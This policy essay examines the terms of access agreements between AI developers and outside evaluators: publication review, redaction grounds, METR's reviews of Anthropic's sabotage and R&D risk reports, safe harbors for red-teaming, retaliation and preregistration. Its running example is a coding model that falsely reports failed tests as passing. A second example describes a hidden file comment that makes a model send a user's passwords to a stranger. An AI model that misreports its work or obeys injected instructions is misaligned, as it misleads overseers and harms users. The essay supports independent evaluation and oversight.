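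### The parts of a review clause

How much a review clause restricts researchers depends on what they have to submit. They can talk freely about the final report after review if the clause covers only that report, but a clause covering every public statement requires clearance for each talk and interview, even when it repeats published facts. A sensible compromise is to require review only for non-public information that the developer has not already cleared.

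The draft the developer sees also matters, because a developer that sees criticism early can fix the problem before anyone else hears of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. Reviews should lead to such fixes, but METR gave only the totals, so readers could not see which criticisms had been removed. When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report in early 2026, it published both versions of its review and listed the nine issues it had removed. An agreement can protect this practice by letting the evaluator publish its first draft too, subject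 to the same redactions.

There is little public evidence on how long a developer needs for its review. METR dated its 2025 review of Anthropic's report October 28, two days after it received the last version, but the two organizations had been exchanging drafts and questions since August. A company lawyer who had never seen the text would need longer. Still, 30 days looks generous for a paper of ordinary length.

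The agreement should also specify when the review period starts and what can pause or restart it. If every question from the developer pauses the period, or every revised draft restarts it, a 30-day review can last six months. Starting the period when the evaluator sends a complete draft, and limiting any later review to new passages, reduces this risk.

An agreement can treat a developer's silence as consent or as refusal. Where the evaluator needs written approval, as in the OpenAI contract excerpts, the evaluator can't publish if the developer doesn't reply. The developer doesn't have to give a reason, and no employee has to be named as having refused. If silence counts as consent, the evaluator can publish the day after the deadline, so a developer that objects has to say so before then.

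The clause should require the evaluator to honor valid redaction requests, but only to consider proposed factual corrections and decide for itself whether to make them. If corrections were also binding, the developer could call an interpretation an error and insist on its removal.

Someone also has to decide whether a redaction request is valid. If the developer decides, it can interpret the list broadly. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its drafts, but decides on and makes the redactions itself. Some developers will find this hard to accept, because they cannot take back a secret once it is public. A neutral lawyer, or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms, could settle disputes within a few days. Until then, the original evaluator would withhold only the disputed passage and publish the rest on time. Charnock and colleagues also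 suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, though this helps only if the evaluator can describe a disagreement without revealing the secret.

Readers need to know where text was removed. In its 2025 report, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this publicly, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was complete. A general note that the developer "requested some redactions" gives much less assurance, since any paragraph might be missing something.

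Rewording is harder to spot than a blacked-out line. When Anthropic checked METR's 2026 review, METR rephrased one minor criticism that had revealed too much about how a new model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it in an appendix. A clause that requires deletions to be marked should therefore also cover rewording at the developer's request.

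### Which grounds the proposals allow

The narrowest workable list would allow redactions only for security and privacy, such as removing instructions for an attack or an employee's name. Even the evaluators' own proposals allow more. The AI Evaluator Forum letter lists intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It allows redaction only to protect "critical interests" in these areas, so a developer could not remove a trivial fact just because it concerned a customer.

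SecureBio, following AEF-1, withholds hazardous information and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by checking BioTIER, an existing reference set, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, rather than by relying on the developer's claims. It also does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed the broadest list of grounds for redaction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Charnock and colleagues report his proposal, a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable.

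| Ground for redaction | Security and privacy only | SecureBio under AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Amodei's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or public safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual privacy | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Only as third-party confidential information |
| Intellectual property | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as commercially sensitive information |
| Other commercially sensitive information | No | Developer may flag it; SecureBio decides | No | Yes |
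| Customers' or other third parties' confidential information | Personal data only | Not listed | Customers' information only | Yes |
| Legally privileged information | No | Not listed | No | Yes |
| Explicit ban on removing unfavorable findings | Not needed | Yes | No | Yes |

Legal privilege mainly protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. Developers have a practical reason to want it on the list, since Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. Without some protection, a company may therefore refuse to show them to an evaluator. A developer could try to stretch this ground by copying a lawyer into every email about a safety incident, but courts generally do not treat an email as privileged just because a lawyer was copied in. Claims of third-party confidentiality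 can also be checked, because they normally rest on a contract or a privacy law that somebody outside the company can read.

Developers can also apply the security ground too broadly, but a security objection does not have to keep the whole finding from the public. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends giving different audiences different levels of detail. The developer receives the full account of a vulnerability so that it can fix the flaw. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public gets a general description that would not help an attacker, so it still learns that the flaw exists and how serious it is.

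The same guidance advises evaluators to withhold some of their test questions, since a future model might otherwise learn the answers in training. Some redactions in a report therefore come from the evaluators rather than the developer, and a good rule for marking redactions would show who requested each one.

### The problem with "commercially sensitive"

"Commercially sensitive" is the ground most open to abuse because a bad safety result is itself commercially sensitive. If the university team's one-in-five figure becomes public, customers may cancel, and a rival can use the number in its advertising. Amodei's list rules out removing the figure simply because it is unfavorable, but the developer can instead object, truthfully, that the figure would help competitors.

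An evaluator will also struggle to dispute a claim that a passage is commercially sensitive, because that depends on the developer's plans and on what its rivals already know, and the evaluator knows little about either. A security expert, by contrast, can judge whether a passage would help an attacker. A security objection also lapses when the developer fixes the flaw, while a company can regard a fact about its business as sensitive for years.

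Developers still have a serious case for including it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about compute (the computing power behind a model) and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that bears on safety. Anthropic presents deep access as a way to handle such material, since evaluators can see the confidential evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published two days earlier, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets.

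The concern is reasonable, because a competitor that learned which training method had improved a model could avoid much expensive trial and error. In 2025, METR agreed that the details Anthropic had redacted would plausibly benefit competitors. A developer that could not protect such details would probably show evaluators less, so the evaluators would have to judge the model on weaker evidence.

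Drafters could keep the trade-secret ground for redaction but narrow it by listing what it covers, such as the amount of compute, training methods and unannounced products, and leaving test results off the list. In doubtful cases, a useful check is whether the developer would object to the same sentence if the result were good. It would presumably not object to the team reporting that the model misreports its tests once in ten thousand runs, so the rate is not a trade secret. It would probably object to the team publishing the number of chips used in training, however safe the model turned out to be.

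Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, point out that some training data is sensitive mainly when a developer shares it in bulk. A well-drafted clause might therefore allow an evaluator to quote one revealing example from a training set but not to publish the whole set.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer uses these grounds fairly, because they cannot see what it removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March 2026, gives one of the few detailed accounts. Anthropic's report argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR commented publicly on the redactions.

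In this part of the review, the evaluator judged redactions to the developer's report rather than its own. This is an easier test of a developer's restraint, since a company is unlikely to put a damaging finding in its own report and then have to remove it.

Anthropic had made five redactions and explained each in a footnote. METR assessed them using four criteria it had first applied in 2025. It considered their general nature and scope, and whether it agreed with Anthropic's publicly stated reasons for them. It also considered whether they reasonably balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's own disagreements with the report.

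| Redactions | Anthropic's stated reason | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Intellectual property protection | Accurate |
| One | Intellectual property protection | Contains no intellectual property, but is commercially sensitive |
| One | Public safety | "Public safety and operational security" would be more appropriate |

METR's disagreements were small. It preferred a fuller label for the last redaction, and it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage, which it did not identify, with little downside. It concluded that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

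METR thought there was good reason to withhold the redacted passage that contained no intellectual property. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's list of grounds, Anthropic would have had to publish it or apply the label too broadly, which gives some support to Amodei's broader list. But the passage was also mislabeled, and only someone who had read the hidden text could have noticed.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's text, under an agreement that let it redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto the whole review. The only change METR reported was the rephrased criticism. METR was able to publish some awkward details learned in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had also told METR that one set of experiments on covert behavior had methodological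 problems, so the model probably performed worse at it than Anthropic had reported.

This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to remove everything embarrassing. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to limit publication review to redactions, with no general veto.

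### Statements of materiality

In a statement of materiality, an evaluator says publicly whether redactions affect its conclusions. This lets readers distinguish a report that has lost a few technical details from one that has lost its main evidence. SecureBio makes such a statement whenever it redacts a report, and Charnock and colleagues recommend the practice for embedded assessments.

The most informative statements include the subject of any material redaction. In its 2025 review, METR identified the only redactions material to its assessment. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR needed this information to judge how capable the models were and whether Anthropic's argument covered both of them. It agreed that Anthropic should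 withhold the details but recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added some explanation to its report. A redaction can therefore be both justified and material, and in that case a summary is a better remedy than a warning alone.

A statement of materiality covers whether redactions changed the evaluator's conclusions, but a reader may need more than those conclusions. If the developer removes the university team's one-in-five figure but leaves the word "sometimes", the team could truthfully say that its conclusion has not changed. A company deciding whether to let the model write its payroll software would still need the figure.

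The statement may also miss conclusions that the evaluator never wrote down. If the evaluator suspects that the model deliberately conceals its failures, but all the evidence is confidential, the evaluator may leave the subject out of the draft. The developer then has nothing to redact, and the evaluator can accurately report that no redaction was material.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows a related gap. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some of the answers led METR to drop a criticism or treat it as less serious. METR tried to mark where this had happened, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of that information in the public report. Its judgment on redactions covered only the five passages removed from the report, and the private answers could not count as redactions because they had never been in it.

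Readers also have to trust the evaluator's judgment of evidence that readers cannot see. An evaluator that wants to keep a good relationship with the developer may call a removal immaterial to avoid a dispute. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check that judgment, much as METR did for Anthropic's report. A government body could also do this, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving one a largely unredacted report when a serious concern remains unresolved. At the very least, the agreement should prevent the developer from editing the evaluator's statement, except to remove any secret it reveals.

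### One draft on two calendars

Suppose the university team's draft contains two findings. One is the embarrassing one-in-five figure for the unreleased model. The other is a security flaw that lets a comment hidden in a downloaded file make the model send a user's passwords to a stranger. The flaw also affects a model the developer already sells.

Under the first agreement, the developer has 30 days for review, is taken to consent if it doesn't respond in that time, and may object only on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property. Under the second, the review lasts until the developer is satisfied.

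| Date | 30-day window with a closed list | Open-ended review |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The team sends its complete draft | The team sends its complete draft |
| March 12 | The developer objects to both findings. The team removes the wording of the attack but keeps the one-in-five figure, because commercial harm is not on the list | The developer objects to the wording of the attack and is still considering the rest |
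| March 31 | The window closes | The developer asks for more time |
| April 1 | The team publishes the figure and a general description of the flaw, and marks the redaction | The team waits |
| April 10 | The developer fixes the flaw, and the team publishes the missing details | The developer fixes the flaw, then asks the team to repeat its tests on a newer version |
| April 20 | The developer launches the model, and customers can look up the result | The developer launches the model, and customers know nothing of the result |
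| September 1 | The paper has been public for five months | The developer approves the whole paper, which now describes an old version |

In the open-ended review, the developer never refuses permission and does not remove the figure. Its initial objection is also valid, because publishing the attack in March would put its customers at risk. But its objection to one paragraph delays the whole paper, and the team still cannot publish after April 10, when the flaw no longer exists. When a developer objects to only part of a report, the agreement should let the evaluator publish the rest on time.

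If the first agreement also allowed "commercially sensitive" redactions and let the developer decide what qualified, the team would still publish on April 1 with a general description of the flaw, but the developer could remove the one-in-five figure. The strict deadline would not prevent this, because it only ensures that something is published on time.

Software security researchers commonly balance publication against the risk of harm by telling a software's maker about a flaw and publishing the details 90 days later, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make this period standard. The deadline works because the researchers do not need the maker's permission to publish. An evaluator bound by an access agreement can publish without permission only if the agreement allows it.

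In the example, a 90-day limit would be a useful backstop, letting the team publish the details of the security flaw if the developer had not fixed it by May 30. That may be longer than many AI flaws require. Makers of ordinary software often have to write a repair, test it and wait for customers to install it, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes repair the system around the model much faster, as Anthropic did with one of the monitoring flaws that METR found. A weakness in the trained model itself can take longer to fix, because the developer may have to retrain it.

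The customary 90 days are meant to give a developer time for repairs, so they don't justify delaying the embarrassing result that the model misreports its tests. Keeping this from customers doesn't make them safer, and the developer doesn't have to repair anything before customers can safely be told. A developer that asks for 90 days to review an entire paper would also be delaying findings that require no repair.

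Even a 30-day review window can be too long before a launch. If the developer in the example had released its model on March 20, the team's result would have come out 12 days after launch, too late for the first customers. An agreement could end the window at launch or after 30 days, whichever comes first. If testing finished late, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the developer might then have very little time to check the report. The evaluator could then publish its main results at launch, after a quick security and privacy check, and leave the detailed evidence for the full review.

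## Keeping access after an unfavorable result

A right to publish lets an evaluator report its findings but doesn't guarantee access for later studies. If the university team publishes its one-in-five figure and loses access a week later, it cannot check whether the developer's fix works, rerun the test for critics or study the next model. A "no revocation for unfavorable results" clause forbids the developer from withdrawing access because it dislikes what the evaluator found. The strength of this protection depends on which ways of ending access the clause covers and who has to prove the developer's motive.

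### Four ways to lose access

Account suspension is the quickest way for a developer to end a researcher's access. An employee or an automated system blocks a login or an API key (the code that identifies a customer's software to the developer). This usually happens because the queries seem to break the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. A researcher who tries to coax a model into harmful answers looks much like a customer who wants those answers.

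Termination ends the whole agreement, and a developer that can terminate at its discretion needs no reason. Removing permissions leaves the agreement in force but makes it less useful, for example by hiding the model's reasoning or cutting the number of queries. Non-renewal means the agreement expires and the developer does not offer another.

| How access ends | What the university team would notice | Does a simple no-revocation clause cover it? |
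|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | The API key stops working | Yes, if the team can show that its result was the reason |
| Termination at the developer's discretion | A notice with no explanation | Only if the clause overrides the general right to terminate |
| Removal of permissions | The key works, but the model's reasoning no longer appears | Only if the clause covers reduced access |
| Non-renewal | Perhaps nothing except an unanswered email | Usually not |

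A clause against revoking access usually doesn't cover non-renewal, because an expired agreement leaves no access to revoke. Even if the clause mentions renewal, the evaluator will struggle to prove a bad motive, because developers have limited staff time and changing priorities, and may reasonably want an evaluator with different skills. New models make the problem worse. A team that keeps access to a model the developer replaced last year, but can't test the replacement, has lost most of what made the access valuable.

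Embedded assessors may also lose access after an unfavorable result. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors cover a first phase, and that OpenAI signed them voluntarily. Unless the agreements settle who takes part in later phases, the assessors will work knowing that OpenAI can decide whether to keep them.

An evaluator that is not invited back also loses what it has learned about the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from METR's previous review of an Anthropic report, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions. A new evaluator would have to ask for all of this, and might not know that some of it existed.

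Developers sometimes need to cut off access quickly. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier that year. Blocking a stolen key would not be retaliation, and giving two weeks' notice first would be reckless. A workable clause therefore has to let developers act on real security problems without letting them use security as an excuse to retaliate.

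### The legal safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is still the most detailed proposal on suspensions. It splits the protection into two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. Two US laws make such suits possible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who tricks a model with a cleverly worded question, and a researcher may not want to risk a lawsuit.

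In return, the researcher has to obey the law and follow a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy covers when to tell the company about a flaw, how long to wait before publishing, how to protect people's privacy, and how to handle the most dangerous exploits. The protection depends on what researchers do rather than on who they are, so they don't have to apply for it. Someone who attacked the model maliciously and later claimed to be a researcher would not be protected.

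The promise covers only civil claims by the company, so it could not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even when done to test a safety filter. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments provide guidance or their own safe harbors for such cases.

Whether researchers keep access after an unfavorable result depends largely on who judges their good faith. As of March 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge it in their policies for security researchers. A company could therefore decide that a researcher whose finding embarrassed it had acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Researchers would then have to be able to justify their conduct in court, which is fairer but expensive.

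### The technical safe harbor

A promise not to sue is little use to a researcher whose account has been suspended. The technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend accounts for research that follows the rules. It is difficult to tell researchers from attackers, and Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to do it.

One option is to let independent bodies approve researchers in advance. A university, government body or nonprofit would receive API keys from the developer, authorize its own network of researchers, and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The paper suggests a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program to which developers already donate credits. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

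Delegation makes it much harder for a developer to drop one troublesome researcher, because the developer no longer approves individuals. But the developer still chooses the organizations, and Longpre and colleagues warn that it could pick very few or leave out the more critical ones. A university with 50 teams on one arrangement may also worry that a hostile paper by one team will end the other 49 teams' access.

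The alternative, for companies that won't give up approval, is an appeal after a suspension. The paper sketches a procedure in four steps:

1. Before starting, researchers register their names, API key, institution, research focus and timeline, along with any topics that would break the usage policy. This tells the company who they are, but unlike preregistration of a study it does not fix their analysis.
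2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching form. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the declared topics and dates, and whether there is evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules. A company that still has concerns can suspend the account, but must explain why to the institution or the supervisor.
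4. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fair time, such as 30 days.

The procedure would catch many honest mistakes, but it has gaps. The suspension comes before the appeal, so a researcher who wins may still have lost a month of access. The company also learns from the form which weakness a team is about to test and when. A company that wanted to look good could fix that one weakness first, or treat that team's key differently. The test of institutional ties is hard for people who work alone to pass, including the one researcher whose suspension the paper describes in detail.

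### Suspensions and company policies in March 2024

That researcher was Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard for him to open new accounts. Midjourney also changed its terms of service to threaten legal action against users who infringed copyright.

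Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public interest research, though Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. This is understandable, but readers can't tell how many cases there were or whether a human decided to suspend the accounts.

The paper also compared seven developers' policies. The table shows the parts that matter to someone who has lost an account. "Partial" ranges from OpenAI's fairly broad safe harbor to Cohere's permission to stress-test its models under certain conditions.

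| Developer | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for enforcement | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

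Only Inflection offered some form of both reasons for a suspension and an appeal, but it had no safe harbor. An appeal without reasons is weak protection because the researcher has to guess which query led to the suspension. At the time, researchers could avoid this risk by using Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that didn't depend on an account Meta could suspend, though Meta could still withdraw the license.

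These policies are now more than two and a half years old, so the table is not a guide to current terms. Calls for protection continued after the paper came out. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reported that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop for people from universities, industry, civil society and government agreed that more legal and technical protection was needed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended safe harbors to policymakers and developers. Their version is narrower because it would protect only auditors and researchers who follow established best practices, and they say it should not leave anyone harmed with nobody liable.

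Some of the most important research has moved away from public accounts. The 2024 safe harbors don't cover that work, where a developer can exclude evaluators by declining to invite them instead of suspending their accounts. The AI Evaluator Forum letter's condition on retaliation covers these evaluators and protects their choice of reasonable methods as well as their conclusions. But even with the secure funding the letter asks for, an evaluator without access can study only the public product.

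### Drafting a stronger clause

The first step is to let the developer end access only for causes on a closed list. The list might include a security breach, deliberate misuse of the model, a serious breach of confidentiality and a legal order. It has to replace the general right to terminate, because a developer that keeps both can ignore the list. It should also avoid vague entries such as "conduct harmful to the developer", which might cover an accurate but damaging report.

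If the developer has to give written reasons, stating the cause and the facts behind it, the university team can enforce the list of permitted causes for withdrawing access. It could reply, for example, that the alleged misuse was a test in its approved study plan. Notice gives the team time to do this before it loses access. Thirty days' notice might suit a disagreement over paperwork, but a developer facing a security threat needs to act at once. The agreement could let the developer suspend the affected key immediately, give reasons within two or three days, and restore access once the team has fixed the problem. A suspension should not affect the team's right to publish what it has already found.

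An outside reviewer decides on appeal whether the stated reason for withdrawing access is true. The reviewer could be a neutral lawyer with a technical adviser, and both sides could agree on the names before work starts. The 30 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest would be too long for an eight-week study unless access continued during the appeal or the developer extended the study to make up the lost time.

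A fixed term, say six months, limits the developer's right to leave early and tells the developer when its obligations end. But the term can end before the team has time to answer an objection. Suppose the team's access ends on March 15, it sends its draft on March 1, and on March 12 the developer objects that the one-in-five figure comes from a faulty test. The team has three days to rerun thousands of trials. If access lasts until the team publishes its report, the developer can't prevent a rerun by waiting for access to expire. Another month or two after publication would let the team answer outside critics, though the agreement should set a final date so that an evaluator can't keep its access indefinitely by never finishing its report.

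None of these terms guarantees the evaluator another study. A clause could bar the developer from refusing renewal because of an unfavorable result, but the evaluator would still have to prove why the developer refused. To address this, the contract could require the developer to show that it had a different reason if it reduced, ended or declined to renew access within six months of an unfavorable draft. Some US whistleblower laws shift the burden of proof in a similar way.

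Developers could fairly object that an evaluator expecting to lose its place for poor work could write a harsh report and then present the loss as retaliation. The rule could also make developers reluctant to accept new evaluators if they feared they could never replace them. A milder term would require the developer to give written reasons for non-renewal and let the evaluator publish them. The developer could still drop evaluators who criticized it, but it would have to explain each decision. Having an independent body select evaluators would go further than any of these clauses, because the developer would no longer decide whom to invite.

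### What a researcher could do about a breach

If the developer cuts off the university team in clear breach of the agreement, the team could sue, but a court is more likely to award money than to order a company to keep cooperating with people it has fallen out with. The loss would also be hard to price, because the team paid nothing for its access and a paper it never wrote has no market value. Even if a judge restored access, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

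A researcher with an ordinary account is worse off. If the terms of service let the developer close accounts without a reason, closing one may not breach the contract. If the researcher does have a claim, it may be for a few hundred dollars in lost fees, which a lawyer might charge for an hour or two of work. A university could pay for a lawsuit, but its managers may not want to sue a company that also gives credits to other departments.

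Large evaluation organizations can afford to sue a developer that cuts off their access, but they have more to lose by doing so. An organization that works with four developers has to consider how the other three would see the lawsuit. The contractual right to access may therefore be most useful in negotiation, where an evaluator can point to the clause and ask the developer to reconsider.

Publicity costs less than a lawsuit, and for a well-known evaluator it is probably the stronger threat. Journalists would notice if a developer dropped METR after a critical review, but they might overlook a small group of academics. Confidentiality terms can prevent evaluators from going public at all, so an agreement should let them disclose that their access ended, when, and the reason the developer gave.

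Small teams may benefit most from a remedy that doesn't require going to court. The agreement could require the developer to restore access while a reviewer considers the team's appeal, and to pay the team a fixed sum if the appeal succeeds. Setting that sum at the cost of repeating the study would avoid arguments about the value of an unwritten paper. The developer would also have to pay the reviewer, because few academics could afford to appeal otherwise. It might also help if universities or a group of evaluators shared a lawyer who knew these agreements.

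### The evidence on retaliation

The suspensions from before March 2024 show that researchers lost accounts while doing legitimate work, but they are weaker evidence that companies punished anyone for a result. Many safety tests broke the usage policy, so an automated filter could have blocked the accounts without anyone at the company knowing what the researchers had found. Southen's case looks more like retaliation, because the suspensions followed research that embarrassed Midjourney and the company then toughened its terms, but the public record doesn't show what Midjourney's staff were thinking.

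Fear of suspension can change research even when no one is suspended. Longpre and colleagues gathered informal accounts from researchers, some of whom copied what earlier teams had safely done or shared their findings only with close contacts. They also describe an incentive to study milder attacks, for example on text rather than on more shocking images. The sample was small and included only people who had chosen to do safety research. It may have overrepresented researchers with complaints, but it also left out anyone the risk had deterred entirely.

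The pressure may be greater on evaluators who need a developer's invitation. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who fears the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing, so he writes a favorable one, though the company never threatens him. The example is plausible, but it can't show how often this happens, and a real case would be hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about an assessment rarely lets readers tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

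The best public evidence on the other side comes from METR and Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

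Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and unhelpful framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

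METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

A developer can receive pointed public criticism and still give the critic more access, as Anthropic did with METR. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in September. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It mentioned METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year as part of their work together.

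But like METR's review of the sabotage report, this one was a fairly mild test, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and the model was already on sale. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to look for another evaluator.

METR is also one of the best-known evaluators in the field, and Anthropic's chief executive had named it in September as an example of the kind of team he wanted to embed. Dropping it a few weeks later would have looked bad. A little-known team that made the same criticisms would not have had this protection.

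If one evaluator criticizes a developer and keeps access, that tells us little about whether the developer punishes critics. Even if the developer revokes access for one in four critics, any single critic has a 75% chance of keeping it. Ten critics in a row keeping access would be much better evidence, since such a developer would spare all ten only about 6% of the time. However, the ten would have to include every critic. The count would miss evaluators who lost access and signed confidentiality terms, as well as those who toned down their reports to avoid trouble.

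In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises a different objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. This objection does not depend on how Anthropic has behaved. Gyges was responding, a month before the October announcement, to a comparison between embedded evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, but an AI developer can remove an evaluator for that reason unless a contract or a law prevents it, however generous the developer has been so far.

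Developers could easily provide better evidence by publishing a list of every evaluator with non-public access, including the dates access began and ended, links to any reports, and the reason each evaluator's access ended. Researchers could then check whether critics lost access more often than other evaluators. The list would be less useful for detecting evaluators who had softened their findings, but it would at least show non-renewals.

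## Fixing the study plan in advance

Researchers with secure access and a right to publish can still produce a misleading result if someone changes the study after the first results come in. The researchers might leave out tests that showed nothing, or the developer might swap the model or withdraw part of the access. Preregistration makes such changes visible because the researchers deposit their plan in a registry that timestamps it before anyone knows the results.

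### What the plan would contain

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) condenses 730 recommendations on AI evaluation, drawn from 52 papers, into a checklist that includes two registrations. Before building a test, evaluators record what it should measure, what access they need and how they will choose the tasks. Before running it, they record their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules. Reuel and colleagues offer the checklist for experts to debate and not as a settled standard, but it covers most of what an access agreement would need.

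The table shows what the university team might register before testing the coding model.

| Part of the plan | What the team might register |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model falsely reports that software passed its tests in more than 5% of runs |
| Model version | The version with a given identifier, and what happens if the developer replaces it |
| Access needed | 3,000 runs over four weeks, with the model's reasoning visible |
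| Tasks | 300 programming tasks drawn at random from a larger set, with a rule for discarding broken ones |
| Scoring | A false report is a final message that claims success when the log shows a failed test |
| Number of runs | Ten per task |
| Planned analyses | The overall rate with its margin of error, and a comparison with the developer's current public model |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 3,000 runs, whatever the results so far |
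| Reporting promise | Publish the result of every planned analysis, including any that show nothing |

The scoring rule probably leaves the most room for argument. For example, the model might write that the tests "should now pass", or refuse to answer. If a tenth of all runs ended in one of these ways, the team could report a rate of 20% or 30% depending on how it counted them. Reuel and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to decide beforehand how to classify refusals, garbled outputs and partial answers.

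The number of runs determines how precise the result can be. At a true rate of 20%, 3,000 independent runs would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But the ten runs on each task tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, the team would in effect have only 300 observations, and the margin would be about 4.5 points. The plan should specify which calculation the team will use, since the smaller margin makes any finding seem more certain.

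### How the plan binds each side

Suppose the new model is no worse than the old one. If the team compares them separately in 20 programming languages, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, at least one language has a 64% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. The team could report only that language to get a headline, or only the languages in which the new model did well to get another invitation. If the team had registered its list of comparisons and promised to publish them all, either choice would be easy to spot. The stopping rule likewise prevents the team from checking its results every evening and stopping when they look favorable.

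The preregistered plan is a dated record of what the developer agreed to. If the developer later hides the model's reasoning, cuts the researchers to 500 runs or asks them to skip some of the tasks, readers will see that the study differs from the plan. Preregistration exposes such changes but doesn't prevent them, so the agreement should include the plan as an annex and require both sides to consent in writing to any change.

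The model version needs particular care. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may be tempted to submit one version for testing and sell another, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the most useful to customers. They suggest giving each version a unique, arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. The developer would still have to assign the identifiers honestly, and an evaluator who can only query the model can't easily check this.

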